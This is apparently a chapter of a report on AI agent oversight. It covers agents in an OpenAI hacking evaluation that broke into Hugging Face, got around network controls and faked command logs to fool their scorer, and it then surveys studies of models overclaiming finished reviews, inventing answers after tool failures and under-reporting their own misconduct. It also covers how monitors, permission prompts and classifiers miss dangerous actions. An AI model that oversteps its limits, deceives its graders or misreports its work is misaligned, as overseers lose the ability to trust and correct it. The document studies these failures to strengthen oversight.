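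Some agents objected, usually to other agents. One asked on the message board for permission to e-mail the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). The first agent complied. Another agent found a private key in a log and asked the agents on the board to contain the problem urgently. Like proper anomaly reports, these messages contained an observation and a requested action, but they went to a group that had no authority over the test and was itself breaking the rules.

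One agent recognised that other agents were attacking Hugging Face, called the activity malicious in its reasoning and declined to take part. From outside, its refusal looked like inactivity, so a supervisor would have learned of it only by reading the transcript.

One weakness in the search for these cases is that Wijk and colleagues analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the agents in the incident ran on. They found that its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent under review, and they could not rule out that its analysis had misled them. It could have missed an agent that considered reporting, but it is less likely to have missed one that contacted a person, because the recipient would have had the message too.

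### Reading the agents' reasoning

The agents were much more open in their chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A person reading that line would have known something was wrong, because it includes both the limit on the agent's authorization and the system outside it.

OpenAI already had monitors that read such notes. A monitor is a separate program or model that watches an agent and flags some of its actions. OpenAI had mostly used them on agents that wrote code for its staff, and much less on research tests. The company says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running then. The first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face data came at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have arrived before the early morning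 of 10 July.

That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, after it knew what to look for, and did not give a false alarm rate. In a hypothetical batch of 20,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly paged someone about one agent in a thousand would send 20 false alarms. A night shift could handle that for a while, but if nearly all the pages it received were false alarms, the cry-wolf effect could set in.

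Transcripts are also less reliable than they look. To fool the scorer, the agents developed a way to make it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and all the cases they found were small tests. However, OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

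The two statements are hard to reconcile. They may refer to different logs, or OpenAI may mean that the logs correctly recorded whatever the agent's tools returned. In that case the logs would be intact but misleading, because the tools had returned a false result. The steps that set up the deception were visible in the transcripts, and the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning. A monitor that read everything would have had a good chance of detecting the deception, but one that checked only the listed commands could have missed it.

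### A pause unless the alarm is false

Under OpenAI's new procedure, the monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing an important security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Responders can also end an experiment themselves.

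The new procedure reverses the default, as JR West's changes did after Nozomi 34. On 27 June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Now, staff who are still unsure after half an hour have to pause the run. This is sensible for tests like these, because a pause wastes some computing time and delays the test, while a missed attack can harm a company that never agreed to take part.

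If notification and investigation had each taken the full 30 minutes after the alert of 19 July, the pause would have come at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. This rough estimate assumes that staff would have treated the alert as severe, that the pause would have stopped every agent involved, and that the rule applies to the security tool that raised the alert, although OpenAI describes the rule for the monitors that read agents' reasoning.

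The phrase "false positive" could be ambiguous in a hacking test. The alert on 27 June correctly reported a port sweep, but a responder could still have called it a false positive because agents in such a test are supposed to probe systems. OpenAI's planned list of triggers should reduce this ambiguity, because it includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents. Responders had evidence of both on 27 June, so the list would have covered that alert.

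In August, OpenAI was still working on other parts of the plan: a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered a page, and rules about who may pause a run and who may approve its restart. Those rules deserve as much attention as the speed of the alerts, because the failure on 7 July was a decision to restart after staff had repaired the damaged service but before the people in charge understood why the agents had attacked it.

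OpenAI's response to such incidents was publicly tested again within a month. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI's report records no stop after similar contact with the internet in May.

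The September response was much broader, and it came before any known break-in at another company during that run. But it is weak evidence that the new alerting rules work, because OpenAI had other reasons to act. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. A company that has just had a major incident is also likely to be cautious for a while, whatever its procedures require.

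### When a developer must tell outsiders

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it linked them to the attack. In its account of the initial response, OpenAI mentions affected companies, lawyers and outside security experts, but no regulator. Whether a report to a regulator was legally required depends on how each law defines an incident.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law names four kinds:

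- access to, or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

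| Rule | Event to report | Deadline | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Date, why it qualifies, a plain description, whether it involved internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | Date, why it qualifies, a plain description |
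| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident, with a separate category for cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, response and causes |

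New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposes no duty in December 2026. The European code is voluntary, but companies that sign it, including OpenAI, can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so only California's fourth category could apply. The agents tampered with their transcripts and got around OpenAI's network controls. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym was designed to measure attacks on target programs, so the exclusion probably does not apply. The deception must also have shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is harder to judge. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people, but hundreds of them had cooperated to break into a real company. Lawyers could argue either side, which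 is a weakness in a rule meant to trigger a report within 15 days.

The European code fits the event better because it explicitly covers cyberattacks and does not require an injury. Its five-day reporting deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 25 July. But the European rules apply to models on the EU market, and an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, played a smaller part in a configuration that customers could not use. Regulators could close this gap by defining a reportable event by what an agent did and to whom, whether or not its developer sells the model.

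None of these rules would clearly have required an outside report after the alert of 27 June or the repair of 5 July, when the only known damage was to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did tell JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software, which was useful for other customers. But no one would learn from a report of a software flaw that a developer's agents have been escaping their tests.

The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident. In a case involving Australia's Medicare portal, the access took place on 18 June 2026. The developer learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The American and European rules may not have applied in Australia, but they offer a comparison. Even if the developer found out on 31 August, it took ten days to tell the government, twice as long as the European code allows for a serious cybersecurity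 breach. It would have met California's 15-day limit only if it found out on or after 26 August.

The developer did not learn of the access for at least six weeks, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that period. A law could shorten it by requiring developers to monitor agents that can reach outside systems, or by counting the reporting deadline from when a monitor first flags the activity. The second option would work only alongside a duty to monitor, because developers could otherwise avoid triggering the deadline by monitoring less.

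## Whether language models report faults and their own failures: the experiments

None of the agents in the Hugging Face transcripts tried to alert a person, but they had no known instruction or channel for doing so. In several experiments in 2026, researchers gave language models a reporting task, a form or a tool, and checked what the models sent. The best model found fewer than half of the faults planted in simulated worlds. Models also often reported unreliably on their own work, though in two experiments a short form removed most of the false reports.

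### Suspected and confirmed faults in a simulated world

In *WorldAuditBench*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted one anomaly in each of 213 tasks across 13 simulated 3D environments. A sack might hang in the air, a fence might let people walk through it, or a poster might vanish without anyone touching it. The agent saw the scene in first person and had 40 actions to explore it. It was told what type of anomaly to look for and given an example from another scene, but was not told which object was wrong.

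The agent filed its findings through a tool with fields for a description, a category, a status and supporting images. In a medieval market, one agent noticed a grain sack that seemed to be floating and filed it as "suspect" with three images. It then looked at the sack from more angles and changed the status to "confirmed", with five images. In the final report, it described the empty space under the sacks and their detached shadow on the ground.

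Few of the reports about Nozomi 34 were as useful as this one. A supervisor could check the conclusion by opening the images, and the two statuses call for different responses, since a suspected fault needs another look and a confirmed one needs a repair. But "confirmed" is only the agent's own assessment, which can be wrong. In another scene, an agent repeatedly inspected the base of an advertising column and reported that the column was floating and the benches were resting properly. In fact, the column was sound and one bench was floating about 60 cm up.

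| Auditor | All anomalies found | Floating, overlapping or wrongly sized objects | Unexplained changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.4% | 89.8% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.3% | 59.3% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 49.2% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.2% | 35.6% | 12.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 15.0% | 22.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 8.5% | 11.9% | 2.5% |

The people were about ten doctoral students in computer science, who had up to ten minutes for each task. The models came closest to the students' performance on faults visible in a single image. The models did worst on changes over time, which an agent can find only by comparing what it sees now with what it saw earlier. Trend was also the element most often lost in the railway cases.

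People who watched recordings of GPT-6 Astra judged that it had brought the anomaly into view in 68.1% of tasks, and it identified the anomaly in 62.1% of those. So in about 32% of all tasks it never had the evidence, and in another 26% it had the evidence but did not report the right fault. Allowing more actions might help a model bring more anomalies into view, but probably not many more. Halving the number of actions Gemini could take on a subset of 126 tasks lowered its success rate from 33.3% to 23.0%, but allowing 50% more than the original number raised the rate only to 34.9%.

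In a second version of the test, a separate model explored each scene for 60 seconds and the language model analysed the recording afterwards. Four of the five language models did worse than when they could decide where to look themselves, and the best of them found 17.4% of the anomalies. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the exploring model reached fewer of the anomalies. But even when the recording showed the anomaly, GPT-6 Astra identified it only 47.3% of the time.

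These scores probably overstate how well the models would do as general inspectors. Without the example and the hint about the type of anomaly, Gemini's success rate on the 126 tasks fell from 33.3% to 15.9%. A dispatcher listening to an odd noise does not get such a hint. The scoring also ignored false alarms. The judge model sensibly rejected vague reports, but it gave full credit for one correct finding regardless of how many wrong ones came with it. A supervisor therefore cannot learn from the success rates how often a "confirmed" report is true, which she needs to know to decide whether to stop.

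### One positive reading, five normal ones and an abstention

An agent that is unsure can also decline to give a verdict. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, used a language model to steer a simulated radio receiver that looks for anomalous signals. The receiver can hear only part of the band at a time, so the model chooses which of six frequency ranges to sample next and when to stop. A conventional detector labels each reading positive or normal. A fixed rule then turns the counts into a report. With p positive readings and n normal ones, the report is

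- anomaly, if p ≥ k₊;
- normal, if p = 0 and n ≥ k₋;
- abstain, otherwise.

The task sets the thresholds k₊ and k₋. Suppose both are 2 and the receiver returns one positive reading and five normal ones. One positive is too few to report an anomaly, but it is enough to rule out "normal", so the system abstains. Zhang and colleagues defend this by pointing out that each reading covers a different range of frequencies at the same moment, so a normal reading in one range does not cancel a positive one in another.

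How seriously should a supervisor take this abstention? The researchers set the detector so that about 5% of readings from normal scenes would be positive. If the six readings were independent, the chance of exactly one positive in a normal scene would be

6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Suppose that a real anomaly produces exactly one positive half the time, which is an invented figure. Exactly one positive is then about twice as likely with an anomaly as without one. If half of all scenes contain an anomaly, as in this experiment, that result raises the probability of an anomaly from 50% to about 68%. If only 1 in 1,000 scenes contains one, the probability rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%. These figures are rough because the readings are not independent, but they show that the same abstention can accompany a probable anomaly or a very unlikely one. Even the unlikely anomaly would be a borderline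 case for the supervisor of the invented railway, whose threshold for stopping was 0.2%.

The word "abstain" is also vague. The rule gives this output when the receiver has timed out and returned nothing, when it has one normal reading and the task requires two, and when it has one positive and five normal readings. In the first two cases, the supervisor should order more readings. In the third, the receiver has used the one attempt the experiment allowed at each of the six ranges. The sensible next step would be to listen again at the frequency that gave the positive, perhaps with another receiver. To know that, the supervisor needs the counts, the frequency and the number of attempts left. An operator who treats every abstention as "nothing found" would repeat the mistake of the dispatchers who took "I cannot judge" to mean "no hindrance".

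The detector also attaches a confidence score to each reading, which Zhang and colleagues state is uncalibrated. For a signal of s decibels, the score is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 10.34)/2)).

A signal exactly at the detector's threshold of 10.34 decibels scores 50%, and a signal of 28.03 decibels, from one of the paper's examples, scores 99.99%. These scores express how far the signal is from the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100%. They are not the probability of an anomaly.

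The language model also had to follow instructions about when to confirm a reading, retry after a failure or stop. After ordinary training, it broke an instruction but still reached the right verdict in 115 of 1,560 runs. Training on examples that paired the same readings with different instructions reduced the number of such runs to 10. But when the researchers changed the requirements, the model broke the rule to retry after a failed reading in all 132 runs where it could have retried. The model was fairly small and the signals were synthetic, so larger models may do better. Still, an operator who rewrites a reporting criterion should test the system again, even if it followed the old wording almost perfectly.

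### What a model reports when its tool fails

RF-Agent's rule explicitly allows it to give no verdict, but many AI agents have no similar provision. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) examined the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building agents and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

Sethi and colleagues then tested what happens without such a rule. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, for facts such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to look up each answer with a tool that always returned something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it declined to give one and cited a false reason, such as not being able to access balances. This label also covers a model that copies out a garbled value as if it were the balance,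 so it does not imply intent.

Under a typical business prompt, 14.1% of 688 answers were dishonest. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool signalled its failure. No answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error status. When it returned the status "ok", 45.3% were dishonest if the value was blacked out and 23.3% if it was garbled. The disabled conflict alert in Zurich on the night of the Überlingen collision was a similar unsignalled failure.

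One added sentence in the prompt required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the lookup before answering. This cut the share of dishonest answers to 0.87%. Sethi and colleagues think it worked because the sentence named a state the model could report instead of giving an answer. Ordinary software can also check the word the model writes. The experiment's main weakness is that another Gemini model labelled the answers, and people checked only 30 of them.

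Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested six models on 100 scenarios in which the failure was always visible to the model. Human annotators labelled 3,600 answers, produced under three kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | Claimed a success without evidence | Invented details | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and claim nothing unobserved | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
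| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

Pressure from the user probably explains the 22.8% in the first row, which seems to contradict the finding that dishonesty disappeared when the tool signalled an error. Among the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested, false claims of success were close to zero when the request was neutral or urgent, but reached 85% when the user demanded a choice that required the missing evidence. They were also common when the user asked the model to hide the failure. The tasks differed for each kind of pressure, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the wording. But it suggests that a supervisor who insists on a yes or no, as the dispatchers did with the technicians on Nozomi 34, makes a false answer more likely.

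The general instruction to be open about limits helped some models more than others. It cut false claims of success from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3. With the four-field form, no model's rate exceeded 2%. Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, the rules and the layout together, so it isn't clear which change made the difference. The annotators could also recognise answers that used the form.

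A larger gap is that neither experiment included a tool that worked, so a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have scored perfectly. Before relying on either form, an operator would need to know how often it produces false alarms when the tools work.

### Claims to have read every file

An agent can also misreport work it was able to do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code for a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for the models to read in full, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers compared this report with a log of what the agent had opened, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

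In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The reports from those 774 incomplete reviews divided as follows:

| Report on the incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have covered everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the first two rows misleading. Claude Opus 5 gave such reports in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6-luna in 96.2%, with the other models in between. Whenever Opus 5 left a gap unmentioned, it also claimed full coverage. Grok 4.6 seldom made a false claim but said nothing about the gap in 65.9% of its incomplete reviews.

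In these tasks, a report that mentioned no gap gave a supervisor poor evidence that the agent had reviewed every file. The agents covered every file in 366 runs and misled the reader in 622. So at most 37% of the reports that mentioned no gap came from a complete review, and the share is lower if any of the 366 reports mentioned one.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that left gaps missed more of them. Agents that covered every file missed 32.4% of the defects, those that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2%, and those that admitted a gap missed 76.8%. Agents in the last group did the worst reviews, but their reports were much better than the false ones because the reader knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

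Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models that left files unread were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead the reader. Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents increased coverage, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

The exact rates apply only to five demanding scenarios, which the researchers designed to make a thorough review difficult. They had also refined the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. Smyth and colleagues also cite some evidence from ordinary use. In a study of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and colleagues (2026), inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This is a percentage of episodes, not of sessions, so it doesn't show how often a user should expect a false report.

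### Reports of the model's own misconduct

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models would report conduct more plainly improper than leaving a file unread. They gave four models mathematics and science questions with a planted hint or an apparently leaked answer. They also gave them requests for personal advice, with a detail such as age included in the user's saved records. GPT-5 read each session and judged whether the hint or the detail had influenced the model.

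The models could report their own misconduct to an AI or human monitor through a form that asked for the type of misconduct, its severity, the reason for the report and an exact quotation as evidence. When reporting was optional, the models filed about 16% as many reports as there were cases flagged by GPT-5. The figure rose to 87% when they had to use the monitoring tools at least once, and to 147% when Golchin and Wetter tied the model's evaluation to using them. This pressure reduced misses, but it also led to false alarms, in which the models reported conduct that GPT-5 had not flagged.

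It did not make the severity ratings informative. Across all conditions, the models filed reports on 478 cases that GPT-5 had rated medium or high, and they rated 474 of them low. They never rated a case high. Golchin and Wetter write that models never self-report high-severity misbehaviour, which is slightly misleading, because the models did report some of these cases under the wrong severity. If an operator had sent only reports rated medium or above to a person, at most 4 of the 478 would have arrived. The models labelled the type of misconduct more reliably. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, for example, correctly labelled at least 95% of the leaked-answer cases they reported. An operator could therefore use the type to decide which reports to escalate and let someone else judge the severity from the quotation.

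GPT-5's ratings are also open to dispute. For instance, it counted advice tailored to a user's age as bias, though the user might have welcomed it. But this cannot explain why the models almost never chose a rating above "low", even for answers that GPT-5 rated as largely determined by a hint.

Most models preferred the AI monitor to the human one. Given three human monitors of increasing seniority, the models sent some reports to the most junior and almost none to the most senior. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models chose the most lenient reader. A simpler explanation also fits, since a model that has already rated its case as minor would have good reason to send it to the most junior person.

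They also attribute the low reporting rate to unwillingness, since these models are good at using tools. But using a tool is easier than recognising that a hint has changed one's answer, and they acknowledge elsewhere that models report their internal states unreliably. The 16% probably reflects a mixture of cases where the model didn't notice the hint's effect and cases where it noticed but didn't report it. These cases need different remedies, because compulsory reporting cannot help with misconduct the model does not recognise.

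Training may do more than instructions. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (December 2025) trained a model to write a separate "confession" after its task, stating where it had broken its instructions. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool when they schemed against their users or developers. According to Golchin and Wetter, this training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. They object that such training teaches a model to use a reporting tool but does not directly target its willingness to do so. It matters more to a supervisor whether the trained model also reports kinds of misconduct that were absent from its training. RF-Agent failed when requirements changed, which is a reason to test this separately.

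A model's chain of thought is another possible source of reports, and the Hugging Face agents were often frank in theirs. But Golchin and Wetter cite several studies, including Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which found that written reasoning can leave out what drove the answer. A suspicious line therefore justifies an investigation, but reasoning that looks normal is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

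### How a model's report differs from a person's

Some of the ways in which a learned system's reports differ from a person's now have measurements behind them, while others rest mostly on argument:

| Feature of a learned system's report | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Training reward shapes it | Argued, with some support from OpenAI |
| Copies of the model share its errors | Partly measured |
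| A score may come without a cause or a probability | Measured for severity ratings; built into RF-Agent's confidence score |
| Its tone carries little evidence of alarm | Argued |
| A supervisor can question it repeatedly at low cost | Low cost is plausible; the benefit is untested |
| A log can show what the system did | Measured for file reviews |

Graders may see a polished final report but not the work behind it, so a model that admits to a gap could earn less reward than one that claims to have finished. Smyth and colleagues propose this as an explanation for their results but say they did not test it. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, but the training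 may have helped, since nobody ran o3 on the same tasks. People also shade their reports to please whoever judges them, but a developer can change a model's rewards and measure the effect on thousands of reports.

A second opinion helps less when both reviewers make the same errors. If two people each miss 40% of faults independently, together they miss only 16%, but two copies of a model that always miss the same faults would still miss 40%. None of these experiments measured where real models fall between those extremes, but some of the errors were very consistent. GPT-5.6-luna's reports were misleading in 75 of its 78 incomplete reviews, so a second report from the same model saying that the review was complete would add little reassurance. A model used as a judge can also share the errors of the reports it grades. In WorldAuditBench, GPT-6 Astra judged every report, including its own.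 It agreed with people 91.7% of the time, but Jiang and colleagues measured this on reports written by people.

Tone was poor evidence of a fault's seriousness on Nozomi 34, where the rules required crews to sound calm. It is probably even less useful in a model's report, because a model can write in any tone regardless of what has happened. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called one case "a low-severity bias" although GPT-5 had rated it high. That was a wrong rating, and the experiments did not measure whether a model's tone changes with the seriousness of the fault. Until someone measures this, a supervisor should rely on checkable facts in the report, such as which limit a reading has passed.

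Repeated questions cost little money. A complete inspection of a 3D scene by GPT-6 Astra cost about $3, and a follow-up question should cost far less. But Smyth and colleagues deliberately asked none after the final report, so their results don't show whether the agents would have corrected themselves. The results on forced choices suggest that questions can also do harm if they press for a particular answer. "Which files did you not open?" is a better question than "Did you finish?" because the supervisor can compare the answer with the log. For a file review, software can list the unopened files from the log without asking the agent.

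## How people respond when an agent asks or expresses doubt

Coding agents write and test software by running commands on a developer's computer. Such commands can also delete files or send private data elsewhere, so many agents ask for permission before they act. Developers approve nearly all of these requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hired testers to supervise a coding agent and put one clearly dangerous command into each session. About 86% of the testers approved it.

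### The permission prompt

A permission prompt shows the developer an action the agent proposes partway through a task, such as running a command, and lets them approve or reject it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked before running a command or changing a file, but could read files and search text without asking. Users could also write rules that allowed certain commands in advance, or click "don't ask again".

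A prompt appears whenever an action's type is on a list, whether or not anything seems wrong. Most prompts therefore concern harmless commands, just as most noises reported to JR West came from things like creaking doors.

If nobody answers, an action that needs approval does not run. This is safe but can leave an agent idle for hours over a routine command. Some sessions run unattended, with no screen on which to ask. In auto mode, where an automatic check replaces most prompts, Claude Code ends an unattended session when it would otherwise ask the user.

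### How often users approve, interrupt and get asked

Users approve 93% of commands according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. One likely reason is that users can judge a plan by what they want, which they know best, but have to work out a command's technical effect to judge it.

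Many users also avoid the prompts. According to the August post, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how this changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

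Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users who approve each action can refuse it at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. The extra interruptions may partly replace those refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many bad actions users missed.

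The agent also stops by itself. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a separate sample, these were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
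| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude itself classified these reasons, and Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying sessions to check them. The agent asks more often on complex tasks, which suggests that it recognises some of its own uncertainty, but does not show that it asks at the right moments. About a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrections, and some of those probably answered questions that Claude should have asked.

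### A dangerous command in an ordinary prompt

The experiment with planted commands is better evidence about attention than the approval rates, because the researchers knew the right answer. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command, which never ran.

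| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same set. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the research on frequent false alarms.

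The testers added little to auto mode's check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%. The combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than auto mode's alone.

The experiment probably underestimates how careful developers are with their own work, since the testers had no data or customers to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result and did not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode stopped during the study. Still, the gap is too large for a moderate improvement in attention to close.

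A survey from outside the company suggests the same. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

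Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more without close review, but the difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not meant to be representative, and the answers are self-reported. The answers cannot show what caused the difference, but they suggest that another warning about dangerous commands would achieve little.

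### A classifier in place of most prompts

Auto mode sends types of action that look risky to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier does not check edits inside the project folder, because a developer can review and undo them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot influence the decision.

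The classifier works in two stages. A fast first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic's engineering post gives the error rates:

| Error | Tested on | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a harmless action | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allows an action the user had not authorised | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
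| Allows data to leak | 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For the user, a harmless action that the classifier blocks is mostly a delay. The agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. This matters because even a rate of 0.4% adds up. In a session with 200 checked actions, the chance of at least one such error is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%,

assuming the errors are independent. If each of them ended the session, long tasks would rarely finish.

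When the classifier wrongly allows an action, the action runs and the user sees no prompt. The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

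The August post reports that Apollo Research, a British safety company, later attacked the classifier with artificial examples and that Anthropic strengthened it in response. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The 17% miss rate on real overreach was measured on a separate set of cases and may or may not have improved.

Auto mode hands decisions back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This escalation threshold is clear, but it doesn't account for the severity of the blocked actions. An agent that tries once to delete a production database and then finds a harmless alternative would not trigger it. A better rule would also require notifying the user of any single blocked action above a certain severity.

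### What the text of a command leaves out

Both the testers and the classifier judged commands largely by their text, which may not reveal what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which should delete temporary files and rebuild a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the prompt would look the same in a project where it removes only a build folder and in one where it removes the source code and its history.

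The Caper system runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records what happens. It then gives a language model a short report of the effects to compare with the user's task. If the model blocks the command, the system restores the workspace. One report concerned a script called `check-deps.py`, which was supposed to check the software a project depends on. The report showed that the script had read a file of passwords and tried to connect to three outside addresses. The report was 3.4 KB, compared with 165 KB for the raw record.

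In one test, Wu, Chen and colleagues hid a destructive step inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. They ran each task only once per system and built the test to contain the kind of harm that Caper detects. On a broader test built by others, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in at least 14.8% with the existing systems.

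The approver in these tests was always a model, so nobody yet knows whether people would do better with the same report. The survey suggests they might, because developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands. A list of effects would give people something similarly concrete to check.

### How readers interpret worded doubt

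An agent can observe that a command deletes 14 files, but not whether the user wants them deleted. It has to ask, and how people respond depends on how the agent words its doubt.

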